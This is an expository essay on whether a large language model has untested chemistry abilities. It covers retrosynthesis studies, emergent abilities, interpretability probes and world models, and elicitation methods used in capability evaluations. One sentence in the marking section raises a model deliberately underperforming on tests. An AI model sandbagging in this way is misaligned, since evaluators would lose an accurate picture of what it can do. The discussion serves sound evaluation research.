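There are far more possible molecules than recorded reactions. Chemists often cite an estimate of around 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, though some estimates are as low as about 10²³. Even at the lowest estimate, storing one bit per molecule would take more than 20 billion times K2's estimated capacity, so no model can succeed across this range by looking up answers.

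A model that knows a few common reactions can propose ways to make an enormous number of new molecules. For example, a carboxylic acid and an amine usually combine to form an amide. Ten thousand acids and ten thousand amines give 100 million possible amides, most of which nobody has made. A model that has learned this one reaction could propose sensible starting materials for nearly all of them. Doing so goes beyond recall but takes little chemical reasoning.

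Sun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction precedents extend retrosynthetic prediction beyond training coverage*, distinguished new molecules from new reactions. They fine-tuned Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to name the precursors of a target molecule. None of the test products appeared in their full collection of 2.71 million reactions. They also sorted reactions by template, a description of how the atoms and bonds around the reacting site change. For each experiment, they took about half of the templates in the test questions and removed reactions that used them from the fine-tuning data. They gave the model five similar recorded reactions with each question, none of which used a withheld template.

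On reactions from 2001 to 2024, the model named the recorded precursors 69.9 percent of the time when it had seen the reaction's template in fine-tuning and 13.0 percent when it had not. On reactions from 2025, the figures were 38.2 and 4.9 percent. These are averages over three different choices of templates to withhold, so the gap probably isn't just because the withheld reactions were harder. Lack of storage doesn't explain it either, since at 1,000 bits each, all 2.71 million reactions would take up at most about a third of the model's estimated capacity.

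The test counted an answer as correct only if it matched the recorded precursors exactly. Zagribelnyy and colleagues criticise this kind of scoring because a molecule often has several workable precursors. The true success rates may therefore be higher, but exact-match scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The 13.0 percent is harder to interpret because the model may have worked out some unfamiliar reactions from related ones, or those reactions may have been in Qwen's original pretraining data, which Sun and colleagues did not control.

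They then restored the missing reactions to the database that supplied the five examples, without changing the model's weights. Accuracy on the withheld templates rose from 13.0 to 58.0 percent for the older reactions and from 4.9 to 23.1 percent for those from 2025. So the model could often apply a reaction absent from its fine-tuning data once it had an example to follow. It had mostly lacked knowledge of the reaction rather than the ability to adapt it to a new molecule.

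Plans for whole syntheses can also rely on familiar chemistry. *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses* (Kamber, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models kept to well-precedented reactions in two of three professors' tests. The planning still isn't trivial, because a large molecule may offer dozens of places to apply a familiar reaction, and most may not lead to a workable route. A new target shows that the model did not recall the whole answer. To show that it reasoned, a test must also rule out that simply matching the target to a common reaction would have been enough.

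### Abilities that appear suddenly

Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, but some test scores do not improve smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones did much better, and called such abilities emergent. On a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. If abilities arrive this way, tests on smaller models might not reveal what a trillion-parameter model can do.

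Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way researchers score the answers often creates the jump. Suppose a model has to write a product of 30 tokens and gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is correct is p³⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
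|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

A test that accepts only exact matches makes steady improvement on individual tokens look like a sudden breakthrough. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic answers, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. Any chemistry test scored by exact match has the same problem. But Schaeffer and colleagues also found that about 8 percent of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, still showed them under more gradual measures.

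Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation for such cases. Most studies train one model at each size, but they trained many, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't.

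As the models got bigger, a gradually increasing share of them fell into the successful group. Someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump when a run happened to succeed. There was also a real threshold, with highly successful runs first appearing at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead. Successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes. The split into two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, so an all-or-nothing metric had not caused it.

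The researchers also tested larger models in a more artificial setup. They took versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news articles mixed with exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the data, the smaller model's scores split into a group near zero and a group at 25 percent or above, while the larger model consistently scored around 25 percent or better. Guessing would give 25 percent because the questions have four options, so most of the jump came from learning to answer in the required format. Only some of the runs also recovered knowledge of the subjects.

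A grammar experiment bears more directly on the dispute between shallow and general competence. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers with three to six layers to turn statements into questions. A model can turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" by moving the main auxiliary verb, which is the correct rule, or by moving the first auxiliary it comes to. Every training example fitted both rules, but the test used sentences such as "The dog that has barked will sleep", where only the correct rule moves "will". With six layers and a favourable mixture of training sentences, most of the 80 models learned the correct rule and scored 100 percent, but some learned the shortcut and scored zero. These models had the same size and training data, so the random seed determined whether their competence was general or shallow.

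### Learned attention patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) looks inside the network for the cause of these jumps. A transformer uses components called attention heads to select which earlier tokens to draw on. To continue a repeated list, for example, a model has to find the last place where the current item appeared and copy what came next.

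Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to repeat a list of numbers, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied with the seed. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose abruptly between one saved copy and the next. The scoring did not cause this jump, because the probability is a continuous measure.

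They then took a model's attention patterns from just after it had learned the task and imposed them on the copy from just before. Changing the patterns in up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier copy apparently already had much of what the task required and lacked only a way to find the relevant tokens. In that sense, the ability could be called latent. However, the experiment does not show that a prompt could have brought it out, because the missing patterns came from a model that had already learned the task.

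Longer inputs made patterns harder to learn in an artificial task where a small transformer had to predict each cell in a row from a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. The model learned when the rows were short, but with 512 cells per row it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues directed its attention to the right cells, it learned almost immediately. The experiment did not involve molecules, but SMILES might pose a similar difficulty because bonded atoms can be far apart in the string.

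### What follows for an untested skill

Larger models acquired skills more reliably in all these experiments. It is therefore reasonable to expect a trillion-parameter model to have abilities that nobody has tested, but not to assume that it has any particular one. If each of 1,000 possible skills had a 90 percent chance of forming in a training run, the model would have 900 of them on average, and only testing could show which. Training several models of this size just to compare seeds would be extremely expensive, so researchers usually have only one run to examine.

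A smaller model's failure on a task is therefore weak evidence about K2, since the smaller model may have been below the threshold or had an unlucky seed. Success by another model of K2's size is stronger evidence, but not conclusive. Average loss helps little, because training loss across the 80 restarted Qwen models varied smoothly around a single typical value even though the exam scores split into groups.

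Performance depends on the amount of relevant training data as well as model size. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the training data instead of 10, most of the smaller Qwen models scored close to zero. When they made up more than 20 percent, all 80 scored around the level of guessing or better. Even a trillion-parameter model may therefore still be weak on rare reactions.

K2 is also far larger than the models in these studies, with about 700 times as many parameters as the largest model Zhao and colleagues tested and 2,500 times as many as the largest Pythia model in the attention study. Baherwani and colleagues note that their tasks are elementary and that more sophisticated abilities may develop differently. Planning a synthesis probably depends on many separate skills. If it needed ten, each with an independent 95 percent chance of forming, all ten would form in only about 60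 percent of training runs.

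## What forms inside the network

A skill learned in training can take different forms inside the network, and its form affects what else the model can do. The network might learn an internal model of a domain, meaning a representation of the situation that it uses for many tasks. In chemistry, it might represent a molecule's atoms, bonds and reactive sites, and use that representation to predict a reaction, estimate a property or suggest precursors. Alternatively, the network might learn narrow rules that each cover some cases. For example, it might output an amide whenever an acid and an amine appear in the SMILES strings, without representing anything else about the molecules.

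Researchers often call an internal model a world model and a collection of rules a bag of heuristics. Both could score equally well on common reactions. A world model would favour the hidden-capability hypothesis, because one structure would support many tasks, including some that nobody has tested. A bag of heuristics would fail wherever it had no rule, as the shallow and patchy views predict.

### Probes and interventions

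A network turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer then updates. Activations differ with each input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

A probe is a small separate program that tries to read a fact from the activations. To build one, researchers run the network on many inputs, save the activations at a chosen layer and label each input with the fact, such as whether a molecule contains nitrogen. They fit the probe to some of these examples and test it on the rest, leaving the network's own weights unchanged. Most studies use a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum:

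score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and w and b are the numbers that fitting adjusts. For a yes-or-no fact, a positive score means yes.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. If the activations just record which characters a SMILES string contains, a probe could detect nitrogen even if the network's answer never depends on it. A powerful probe may also learn to compute the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) cites a finding by Hewitt and Liang that sufficiently flexible probes can score well even on random representations. Researchers therefore need controls, such as the one in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025), which compares each probe's score with its score on the same network before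 training.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change some activations, let the remaining layers run and see how the output changes. They can set a neuron's output to zero (ablation) or shift the activations in a direction that a probe has found. In activation patching, they run the network on two prompts and copy activations from one run into the other. If the output changes to match the copied information, and copying from an unrelated prompt has no such effect, the later layers probably use that information. A failed intervention is less conclusive, since the network may hold the same information in several places.

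### The Othello experiments

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc captures any unbroken line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the captured discs change colour. Each move must capture at least one disc, so the legal moves depend on the state of the board, which a written list of moves does not show.

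Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, on such lists. It received only the sequence of squares, never the rules or the board. The most studied version was trained on games of random legal moves, so it could not succeed by learning good players' habits. It predicted legal moves more than 99 percent of the time, according to Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*.

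Li, Hopkins and colleagues first used linear probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty, but the error rate was above 20 percent. More flexible probes lowered it to between 1.7 and 4.6 percent in the deeper layers, which suggested that the network tracked the board in some complicated form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were more than 99 percent accurate from the end of the fourth layer.

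OthelloGPT did store the board in a simple form, but it labelled each disc relative to the player whose turn it was, while the first probes were trained to detect colour. Relative labels let the network apply the same rules on every turn. Recovering a disc's colour from them also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot combine the two facts correctly. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. Shifting the activations along the directions found by the new probes changed the network's predictions, so OthelloGPT did use its internal board.

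In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways.

Other researchers asked how OthelloGPT computes the state of the board. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron, found in earlier work, that follows roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The neuron handles only this move and pattern, whereas a general procedure would follow each line outwards from the new disc to the end of the capture.

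Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict how strongly the neuron would respond. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced rule-like neurons with the trees' predictions, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those neurons.

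Researchers also ablated only the neurons that matched one way of making a capture from a given square. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of positions where the move depended on that pattern, compared with 0.8 percent of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. Particular neurons therefore handle particular cases, but the move usually kept more than 1 percent of its original probability, so other mechanisms probably support it too.

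These results are compatible with the earlier finding of an internal board. Neurons in the early layers build the board, and those in layers 5 and 6 use it to find legal moves, so an internal model can consist largely of narrow rules. Such rules can cover nearly every case in Othello because there are only 64 squares and eight directions. Chemistry has far more combinations, so a similar set of rules would be more likely to have gaps. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the method to a class of games with different starting boards, rules for legal moves and rules for updating the board.

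Narrow rules also seem to explain some arithmetic. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Nikankin and colleagues that attributes language models' arithmetic to a bag of heuristics. Suppose a model has to add 47 and 35. One rule might favour answers between 80 and 90, and another answers ending in 2. Together they give 82, although neither rule performs addition.

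But training can produce more than reflexes of this kind. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, internally represents the best future moves and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on these representations. Leela is not a language model, and it receives the board directly, so the result shows only that a transformer can learn to look ahead.

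### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues tested for an internal model without reading activations. They argued that a network with such a model should use it when learning a related task from a few examples. Planetary motion suited the test because Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry, but explaining them and answering other questions about force and motion required Newton's law of gravitation.

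They simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of planetary positions. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position, and its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

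Vafa and colleagues then created 100 small datasets in which the correct output depended on the system's physical state, such as the planet's relative position and velocity. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset. If the network represented that state, the copies should have given similar outputs for systems in similar states. Instead, they often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

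A second test asked the network for the force between the sun and a planet, which Newton's law gives as:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on true forces and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. When they gave a simple prediction method the true physical state, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics.

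The team also tested networks trained on Othello. These tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves, which were all they had needed to predict in pretraining. Pretraining made almost no difference to how consistently the transformer treated identical boards. It scored 0.70 with pretraining and 0.71 without, where 1 is perfect. Yet when the same kind of network was trained to tell which player had more discs, its accuracy was 95.6 percent with pretraining and 75.4 percent from random weights. So pretraining had given the transformer something useful for a new task that the consistency score did not detect.

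General language models did badly on a small version of the force test. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, without saying that these ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so they seem to have failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and later models may do better.

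In the most informative reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing the coordinates into 7,000 tokens hid the geometry, because the network starts with no information about which tokens represent neighbouring positions. In Vafa and colleagues' network, linear probes recovered the coordinates from the token representations with an R² of only 0.86. That is too coarse to give the accurate distances that the law of gravitation requires.

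Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on continuous coordinates in a simpler setting with one planet per system. They added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see:

| Past positions visible | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
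| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, when given 100 positions, and to calculate the force, as Newton did, when given two. The ellipse method also gave better predictions further ahead. A network can therefore learn a coherent model of its domain other than the one researchers were looking for. This makes the absence of a law of gravitation weaker evidence that a network has learned only a bag of heuristics. The result also supports part of the original claim, because accurate prediction did not lead to Newton's law until Liu and colleagues restricted the network's input. Their evidence comes from probes, so it does not show whether the networks use the quantities the probes found.

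In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to the fine-tuning instead. When they repeated the orbital experiment, fine-tuning changed the deeper layers so that the network relied on constants such as mass and discarded quantities that vary along the orbit, such as speed and distance. Before fine-tuning, linear probes recovered the inverse-square relation with a correlation above 0.90 on systems outside the training range, but afterward the correlation was about 0.05.

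If they are right, a failed fine-tuning test doesn't show that the knowledge was absent. But the network could not apply that knowledge to the new task, and a chemist who needs a synthesis route gains little from information that only a probe can extract.

### Information that models do not state

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) also looked for this kind of gap in ordinary language models. The researchers sorted users' requests by whether each one needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, such as a booking. They fitted linear probes to activations from just before the models began to answer 1,600 labelled requests. They also asked the models to classify requests, giving them an explanation of the categories and four examples.

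On 920 test requests, the probes got all three labels right 92.5 to 94.8 percent of the time, depending on the model. The models' own answers got all three right only 54 to 69 percent of the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right and the model's answer was wrong on 29.6 percent of requests, while the reverse happened on 3.6 percent.

The comparison was uneven, however, because the probes were trained on 1,600 examples and the models were given four examples. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs, trained on the same 1,600 requests, scored 83 percent, better than all four models' answers. Much of the probes' advantage over those answers may therefore come from learning how the researchers drew their categories. The probes kept a clear lead on requests with misleading wording, where they scored 58 to 62 percent and the best text-only classifier scored 39 percent, so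 the activations contained more than obvious keywords.

Choo and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they cannot tell whether the models use this information. The four models they studied had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The labels also describe what a request requires rather than what the model can do. The study supports the idea that a network can encode more than its stated answer reveals, but it is not evidence of a hidden skill.

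### Molecules inside general language models

Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, provide stronger evidence from chemistry because they combined tests of behaviour with interventions. They studied seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, two of which had extra chemistry training. For 896 approved drugs, they asked the same questions using the common name, the systematic chemical name and the SMILES string. The percentages of correct answers for three of the models show the pattern:

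| | Medical use, from name | Medical use, from SMILES | Benzene ring, from name | Benzene ring, from SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0 (14 billion, chemistry-trained) | 38.8 | 2.1 | 76.7 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 37.8 | 1.2 | 58.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2 (72 billion) | 43.5 | 0.9 | 71.0 | 84.3 |

ChemDFM-v2.0 wrote the correct drug name for 62 of the SMILES strings. For these drugs, it gave the right medical use 40.3 percent of the time when given the name and 3.2 percent when given the string, so the gap is not simply a failure to recognise the drug. Adding the name to the string restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

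Saadi and Wang then paired one drug's SMILES string with another drug's name. The models' answers about identity and medical use mostly matched the name, while their answers about benzene rings still matched the string. The models seem to have no single representation of the molecule that they use for both kinds of question.

Activation patching gave similar results. Saadi and Wang copied the activations at the last token of a prompt that used the drug's name into the matching prompt with its SMILES string. At the best layer, this closed at least 76 percent of the gap in the probability of the correct answer in every model. Copying from a different drug made the correct answer less likely. The best layers were between halfway and five-sixths of the way through the network. By then, the copied activations may already have contained the answer rather than just the drug's identity, so the experiment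 doesn't show where in the network the processing of the SMILES string fails.

Saadi and Wang also partly repaired the missing link by training a small add-on for each molecule to make the model respond to the string alone as it would to the string and name together. The training supplied no medical facts, but it raised the number of facts the 72-billion-parameter model retrieved per molecule from 0.01 to 0.85, compared with 1.34 when the prompt included the name.

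An ordinary test can miss this knowledge, because someone who asked only in SMILES would conclude that the models knew almost nothing about these drugs. The results are also evidence against a general internal model of molecules. However, they may not carry over to synthesis, because people usually record a drug's medical use under its name, whereas a model could in principle work out a reaction from the structure.

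Written answers can also be more accurate than linear probes. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) compares the two in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The written answers gave much better estimates of a molecule's polar surface area and its tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water. The model may calculate such properties as it writes instead of storing them in a form that a linear probe can read.

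Models trained only on molecules also show some internal structure, though it can depend heavily on notation. *SMolLM* (2026) studied a small model that processes each string in repeated passes. Probes could detect how deeply brackets were nested before they could detect which rings were still open. Both are part of SMILES grammar, so tracking them need not involve chemistry. In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) found that a valid string in an unusual order disturbed a model's representations more than an invalid string did. If the model mainly represented the molecule, the invalid string should disturb it more.

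There appears to be no probing or intervention study of molecules or reactions in a trillion-parameter model. Moonshot has released K2's weights, so researchers could run one, but for models with private weights, outsiders have to rely on behavioural tests with altered tasks. Larger models might eventually connect a molecule's name to its structure, but the 72-billion-parameter model had not, and its gap between name and SMILES was the widest of the seven models.

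## How a capability goes unmeasured

A test score depends on the test as well as the model. The tester chooses the wording of the question, the form of the answer, the time and tools available, the number of attempts and the method of marking. Poor choices can hide a capability or make the model appear to have one it lacks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on elicitation when testing for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators need to know the most that anyone could get a model to do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* counts both careful prompting and access to external tools as elicitation. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, includes elicitation experiments in its guidance for outside evaluators.

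### Wording, format and notation

Suppose a tester asks what forms when 4-aminophenol reacts with acetic anhydride. With one equivalent of anhydride the main product is paracetamol, but with two or more the oxygen atom can react as well. A model that assumes the larger amount will be marked wrong even if its chemistry is sound, and a question that leaves out a reagent may have no single right answer. A question that names the type of reaction has a different problem, because it doesn't test whether the model can recognise the reaction itself.

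A strict answer format can hide a skill, as it apparently did for some of the restarted Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues tested. In its guidelines, the evaluation organisation METR (2024) advises testers to make sure that a model follows instructions, uses its tools in the right format and makes a reasonable attempt at the task. Testers should then sort the remaining failures by whether better elicitation could fix them. Multiple-choice questions can exaggerate a skill, because a model can rule out unlikely options or guess.

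Notation mattered greatly in Saadi and Wang's drug experiment, where models that knew a drug's use from its name could hardly ever give it from the SMILES string. Notation can also leave out information. Liu (2026) proves in *LLM Capability Limits* that if two cases with opposite answers have the same input, no further computation can raise average accuracy on the pair above one half. For example, the two mirror-image forms of carvone smell of spearmint and caraway. Without the @ signs that can distinguish them, both forms have the same SMILES string, so a model could only guess which smell to name.

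A model can look more capable than it is if the tester copies a molecule's SMILES string from a public database, because the model may have seen that string next to the answer during training. Starting the string from a different atom removes some of this advantage without changing the molecule.

### Thinking time

Many models reason in writing before they answer, so a limit on tokens also limits how much they can reason. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limit to between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt for six OpenAI and Anthropic models, the newest from March 2026. Published tests typically allow about 64,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields) and 1 million on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics problems). Scores on both kept rising well beyond those limits.

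AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved scores on two sets of software tasks by about 25 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the limit stopped at 5 million, scores improved by about 22 percent. In AISI's own cybersecurity tests, models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit may hide more capability as models improve.

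A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. It has checked this only for cybersecurity and software. If chemistry is similar, a test that allows a few thousand tokens could measure whether a model recalls common reactions, but not whether it can plan a synthesis that would take a chemist days.

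Extra tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual token limit. AISI thinks more compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Chemistry probably falls between medical conversations and coding, since software can check that a SMILES string is valid and that the atoms balance, but can't confirm that a reaction will work in a flask. The gains on software tasks are therefore a poor guide to how much chemistry ability a short test would miss.

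### Repeated attempts

A tester can also spend tokens on letting the model try again. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2 percent chance of answering correctly on each attempt looks almost incapable in a single trial. Over 100 attempts, it has about an 87 percent chance of being right at least once, because 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. This could reflect a real skill that the model uses unreliably, but it could also be luck. A model that guesses blindly among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so it has a 94 percent chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts (pass@10).

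| Attempts | 2% chance per attempt | Guessing among four options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 25% |
| 10 | 18% | 94% |
| 100 | 87% | over 99.9% |

Chemistry questions that seem open-ended can have the same problem. A model might know only that the acetyl group attaches to either the nitrogen or the oxygen of 4-aminophenol. If it chose between them at random each time, it would have a 97 percent chance of naming paracetamol at least once in five attempts. A high pass@k is evidence of skill only if it clearly exceeds the pass@k expected from guessing among the plausible answers.

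An average success rate can also hide how many problems a model can solve. Suppose a model succeeds on 2 percent of single attempts across a test. If every problem has the same 2 percent chance of being solved, the model should solve about 87 percent of them within 100 attempts at each. If half the problems have a 4 percent chance and the rest have none, it should solve only about 49 percent, and more attempts would not help with the other half.

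Someone also has to pick out the correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt under two conditions. In one, the program only confirmed that it had saved each answer. In the other, it showed whether the answer was correct. With that feedback, a model could solve any four-option question by elimination in at most four submissions, but the researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submission raised scores on every set of tasks, and the feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and one of the software sets. A chemist who receives 100 proposed products would have to run the reaction to get such feedback.

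### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared early ways of improving a finished model by estimating how much extra training would have had the same effect:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that performs equally well without the added method. For instance, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on some tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 20.

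| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | more than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | more than 26 on one language test, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Toolformer | more than 20 on some tests | the same |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | more than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

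Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains also tend to be narrow, whereas extra training compute usually helps on many kinds of task.

Some methods in the table are better evidence of a latent ability than others. Asking a model to reason step by step adds no knowledge of the subject, so any improvement must come largely from what the model could already do. A calculator or search engine supplies something the weights may lack, so the score measures the model and tool together. With a search engine, a chemistry model could find the published route, and planning environments like the one Li and colleagues built for GPT-5.5 also perform part of the task. Toolformer also needed fine-tuning, which may create a skill rather than reveal one.

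Tools usually come as part of a scaffold, the program around a model that determines what the model sees and what happens to its output. METR (2024) built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The simplest one interpreted the model's text as commands, while the most complex generated eight possible actions at each step and carried out the highest-rated one.

Later measurements show that scaffolds still matter, though not for every model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on everyday research tasks that involve browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another had it write a full plan before starting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage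 points excluding attempts affected by a software fault, or 14 points including them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varied by no more than 6 points.

The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool, which may explain part of Opus's gap, and Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money. Even so, the results contradict his preregistered prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. He also cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, solved 33 percent of a set of software problems with weak elicitation and 62.2 percent with strong.

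Gains this large mean that a single low score cannot rule out a capability. But they only partly support the hidden-capability hypothesis, because none of these studies shows that the extra successes extend to problems unlike those in the training data.

### Marking

Exact-match marking can reject good answers, as Zagribelnyy and colleagues argue in the case of precursors. Mistakes in the answer key have the same effect. If 5 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect chemist would score about 95 percent.

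Other methods can overstate a model's ability. Testers often have a language model mark answers that have no fixed form, and even if it rarely errs, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer grows with repeated submissions. Suppose, for illustration, that the marking model accepts 1 percent of incorrect answers. A model that submits 100 different wrong answers would have a 63 percent chance of having at least one accepted. McFadyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to mark Humanity's Last Exam, and in the version with feedback they ended an attempt at the first answer it accepted. Most wrong answers on that exam may be easy to recognise, but a long series of submissions needs a very reliable marker.

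A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case even a carefully designed test could understate what it can do.

### A skill that ordinary prompts did not reach

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) observed a skill in image models before ordinary prompts could bring it out. They trained small diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then tested whether the models could draw small blue circles, which were absent from the training pictures. The prompt was a short list of numbers that specified colour and size.

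In some of the five training runs, ordinary prompts produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, but in the others they never worked reliably. Park and colleagues also tried shifting the model's internal activations along directions that corresponded to colour or size, and exaggerating the colour in the prompt by asking for a stronger blue. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

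Neither method worked before that point, which suggests that the methods relied on something the models had learned rather than forcing the right picture. After 2 million steps, a model trained on photographs of faces still couldn't draw women with hats from ordinary prompts, but interventions on its activations produced them.

The result is better evidence of a latent ability than the attention experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, because they had to take patterns from a later copy of the model, while this result required only a stronger blue in the prompt. Park and colleagues suggest that generative models may have hidden capabilities of this kind, but they acknowledge that their pictures were very simple and mostly artificial. They also knew exactly which skill they were looking for, whereas a chemist who suspects that a language model has an unknown skill would not know which part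 of the prompt to exaggerate.

### Searching for unknown abilities

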